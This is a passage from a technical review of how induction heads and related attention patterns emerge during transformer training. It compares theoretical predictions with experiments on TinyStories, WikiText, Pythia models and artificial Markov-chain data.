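| Output | sη | Step 1 | How often each token follows each other token |
| Value | s²η²/2 | Step 2 | Those frequencies combined with which tokens occur earlier in the context |
| Attention, by token | s⁴η⁴/8 | Step 3 | Which tokens help predict what comes next |
| Attention, by lag | s⁴η⁴/8 | Step 3 | Which lags help predict what comes next |

The growth rates for value and attention are approximations for large s. If sη is 0.02, the growth factor is about 0.02 for the output weights, 0.0002 for the value weights and 0.00000002 for both kinds of attention. Early in training, attention has therefore grown far less than the output weights, even though all the weights train together.

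For the positional weights, the formula scores each earlier token by how well it predicts the next token, based on statistics of the whole dataset. It subtracts the average score over the available positions, then averages the result for each lag. A lag gains weight if its tokens are more useful than average, which is the same rule that the softmax gradient follows in the toy models. However, the formula counts only a token's direct contribution to the prediction. A previous-token head is useful mainly through the second layer, and that indirect benefit appears only in smaller terms that the formula leaves out.

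The formulas are also the same for every layer, because the residual stream connects each layer directly to the output. They therefore support the prediction that output weights are learned before attention, but they do not predict that second-layer attention is learned before first-layer attention. In the WikiText-2 run in *How Transformers Get Rich*, the positional weights grew before the query and key weights, which suggests the opposite order.

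To test the formulas, Im and colleagues trained a three-layer attention-only model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. They compared each weight matrix with its prediction using the cosine, which is 1 when the two have the same direction. With a learning rate of 0.005, the lowest cosine in 100 passes through the data was 0.9995 for attention, 0.9992 for the value matrices and 0.9985 for the output. They don't report this figure for the positional weights. With a learning rate ten times as high, the cosines for all the matrices stayed above 0.9 for 30 passes and above 0.7 for 100, by which time the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35.

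This is the closest numerical match between theory and text-trained weights among these studies, but it is an experimental result that goes well beyond what the theorem guarantees. At the lower learning rate, the theorem covers only the first five of the 3,200 steps in 100 passes, so it does not explain why the match lasts so long. Even within those five steps, the proved error bound for the attention and positional weights is more than a hundred times as large as the predicted weights.

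The match also provides little evidence about working attention heads. When Im and colleagues removed the predicted part of a layer's attention weights from the model with a loss of 5.35, the loss rose to at most 5.36. Removing the predicted part of the output weights raised it to 8.29. At this stage, the model's predictions hardly depended on the attention pattern the theory describes.

They compared the predictions less directly with Pythia-1.4B, a language model with MLPs and many heads per layer. Early in training, the similarities between tokens in its attention weights strongly resembled the predicted ones in every layer except the first. The resemblance then faded, starting in the earlier layers, and individual heads seemed to specialise first in the middle of the network. This comparison covers only the token part of attention, so it does not test how heads learn lags.

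### What sets the time of emergence

Aoyama and colleagues developed a formula to predict the number of updates before induction heads form. They fitted it to 35 models with between 50 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed tokens makes the fit look better than it is, because both token counts depend on the known number of tokens per update. In models left out of the fit, the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variance in the number of updates.

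For six settings, they repeated the training with three random seeds. The averages compare with the formula as follows:

| Sequences per batch | Context length | Observed updates | Updates from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 15,600 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,700 | 6,600 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,200 | 2,800 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,900 | 1,800 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 1,300 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 780 |

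Muşat and colleagues predict that doubling the context quadruples the number of steps needed to learn, but these models needed fewer updates when contexts were longer. This contradicts the simplest reading of the theory. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that a longer context provides more tokens per update, contains more repetitions and makes the right token harder to find. The lookup task isolates the last of these effects. Aoyama and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Zucchet and colleagues on a similar recall task, in which longer contexts delayed learning.

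The table suggests that the first two effects weaken at longer contexts. Going from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens reduced the number of updates by only about 11%, while the formula predicts 35%. In other runs with still longer contexts, the heads appeared to form later, but Aoyama and colleagues are unsure whether this reversal is real. If it is, the difficulty of retrieval would eventually outweigh the first two effects in language models too, but no one has shown that it would then grow quadratically.

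Theories based on exact gradients leave out batch size, which mattered a great deal when batches were small. But when the batch size rose from 128 to 512 sequences, the number of updates fell by only about 16%, while the formula gives a 40% drop. This would be expected if large batches already give nearly exact gradients, so the theories may describe large-batch training better.

The absence of a model-size effect fits the proof by Muşat and colleagues that the same 19 numbers describe training at any embedding dimension. But the evidence for larger models is more limited, because all the models above 350 million parameters were Pythia models with the same batch size and context length.

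The content of the data matters as well. Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text from the bigram statistics of web text and controlled two quantities: how often a token repeats an earlier one, and how often a repeated token has the same successor as before. They call these frequency and reliability. In 60 models with 64-token contexts, induction heads formed roughly when

reliability > 0.156 / frequency^0.378

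If 10% of tokens are repeats, about 37% of those repeats must be followed by the same token as before. The reliability of repeats matters more than their frequency. Heads formed with 10% repeats and 30% reliability, but not with 30% repeats and 10% reliability, although both texts contain equally many repeated pairs. This may be because rare repeats only make the average gradient smaller, while unreliable repeats make copying a poor way to predict.

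This boundary does not carry over to natural text. In 64-token passages of the web text tested, about 17% of tokens are repeats, and only about 7% of these are followed by the same token as before. Under the formula, induction heads would need about 30% to form, yet they do form at this context length. This may be because natural repetitions cluster in certain passages and words, such as names split into several tokens, whereas the artificial text spreads them evenly.

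Another experiment is harder to reconcile with the theory. When the underlying chain made each token independent of the previous one, no head developed the usual induction attention, even at 90% frequency and 90% reliability. The imposed repetitions alone should make the previous token worth copying. Other measures showed partial copying, so these networks may have used a different mechanism, which Aoyama and colleagues do not explain.

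On the image-label task, Singh and colleagues found that adding image classes delayed only the matching part of the circuit, while adding labels delayed only the copying part. The effect of adding labels agrees qualitatively with the calculation by Bietti and colleagues, in which the first gradient step on the output weights becomes weaker as the vocabulary grows. Muşat and colleagues could not have predicted this effect, because a single number in their model controls the copying of every label.

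### Simple statistics first

In the toy models, networks first predict from token frequencies, then from bigrams and then from longer contexts. According to Chen, Lin and colleagues, earlier studies of language models found a similar progression, from single-token statistics to longer n-grams. But a language model can store in its weights that "the" is common in English, whereas the networks in Edelman and colleagues' Markov-chain experiments had to count the tokens in each new sequence. Finding that a language model learns the frequencies of English first therefore doesn't show that it also goes through a stage of counting tokens in context.

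Even the first statistic a model stores depends on its architecture. In the model of Im and colleagues, the residual stream carries the current token directly to the output, so the model learns bigrams in the first step. The model of Chen, Lin and colleagues lacks this connection and trains its embeddings, and it learns overall token frequencies first.

Chen, Lin and colleagues prove their stages for a chain that either repeats its current token or draws a new one from fixed frequencies, with one token more common than the rest. If all the weights start small, training proceeds as follows:

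1. The embeddings and output weights align with the token frequencies, while attention hardly changes.
2. The model reaches a saddle point, where it predicts the same frequencies after every token. The query and key weights then grow exponentially, and all tokens attend increasingly to the most common one.
3. As attention grows, the embeddings of the common token and the others change in opposite directions. This weakens the other tokens' attention to the common one.
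4. Small differences in frequency between the rarer tokens allow a new direction to form in the embeddings, and the cycle can begin again.

The second stage shows how attention with separate query and key matrices can escape the frequency plateau.

Chen, Lin and colleagues also trained the same one-layer model on WikiText and TinyStories. In one WikiText example, attention from the word "continue" was first spread out, then focused on the very common whitespace token, then spread out again and finally focused on "continue" itself. TinyStories produced a similar pattern. The agreement with the predictions is qualitative and rests on a few selected tokens. The model has no position encoding, so it could not have learned a previous-token head, and the cycle has so far been shown only for semantic attention.

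A trained network may still use simpler statistics once it can use longer contexts. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, prove that an induction circuit can combine statistics from shorter and longer contexts. Their construction has one first-layer head per lag, like the one Nichani and colleagues use for several parents. When contexts are two tokens long and both positions count equally, an earlier context gets the weight e^(2β) if both tokens match the current context, e^β if one matches and 1 if neither does.

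Suppose there are 100 earlier contexts and five equally likely tokens. On average, 4 contexts match fully, 32 match on one token and 64 do not match. At β = 5, the full matches receive about 95% of the attention, so the head comes close to counting only exact matches. At β = 2, they receive 42%, the partial matches 46% and the rest 12%. In the theory for causal graphs, attention to partial matches is an error that disappears as β grows. But it can help in short sequences, where exact matches are too rare for reliable estimates.

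A special token at the start of every sequence adds another correction. If it always attracts some attention and contributes equally to every possible next token, it in effect adds a constant to each count. For a first-order chain with three possible tokens, giving the start token the weight of three exact matches adds one to each count. This reproduces the estimate of 6/11 from the in-context Markov chain task.

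Trained networks used both methods. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues tested the networks on second-order chains with five possible tokens. In one version, contexts with the same last token tended to have similar successors. On this version, the networks gave more weight to matches at lag 1 than at lag 2 and outperformed every rule that only adds a constant to the counts. A construction with only two trainable numbers did about as well as a standard transformer with LayerNorm and an MLP. The tests used artificial sequences, so it is still unclear how much induction heads in language models mix context lengths.

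Numerical agreement on the final predictions is easier to find than agreement on how the heads form. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained small transformers on sequences in which each token encodes the states of two independent Markov chains. They then scrambled the token labels and calculated how much worse an ideal predictor would do if it still expected the original structure. After 1,024 tokens, the ideal predictor lost 2.299 bits per token and the transformer lost 2.309. This close match shows that training found nearly the right prediction rule, but many different sequences of learning stages could lead to that rule.

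### Predictions without a language-model test

The largest gap in this evidence concerns the previous-token head. Aoyama and colleagues tracked induction heads, and Im and colleagues did not follow the growth of individual lags in their text experiments. So none of these studies shows whether a language model's second layer begins matching before its previous-token heads are complete.

These comparisons also don't test the finer predictions about lags in language models. One is a temporary preference for odd lags, which would need a different form in natural text. Another is that heads first attend to the same lag, the most informative one, and then shift away from it one at a time. Researchers could look for this second pattern by recording each head's average attention to every lag throughout training.

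The predicted jumps with dataset size are also untested, both the one from position to content and the one from averaging to copying under softmax. Aoyama and colleagues trained each model on a billion tokens in a single pass, so their runs cannot show whether a jump occurs at some dataset size.

Edelman and colleagues' finding that useful token frequencies delay the induction circuit has also not been tested on natural text. Aoyama and colleagues varied the shape of the frequency distribution in their artificial data, but in those experiments they recorded whether induction heads formed, not when.

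The lack of early checkpoints makes it hard to study when induction heads form in existing language models. Aoyama and colleagues found only the Pythia family suitable for this. The first available OLMo checkpoint comes after about four billion tokens, when the heads have probably already formed.
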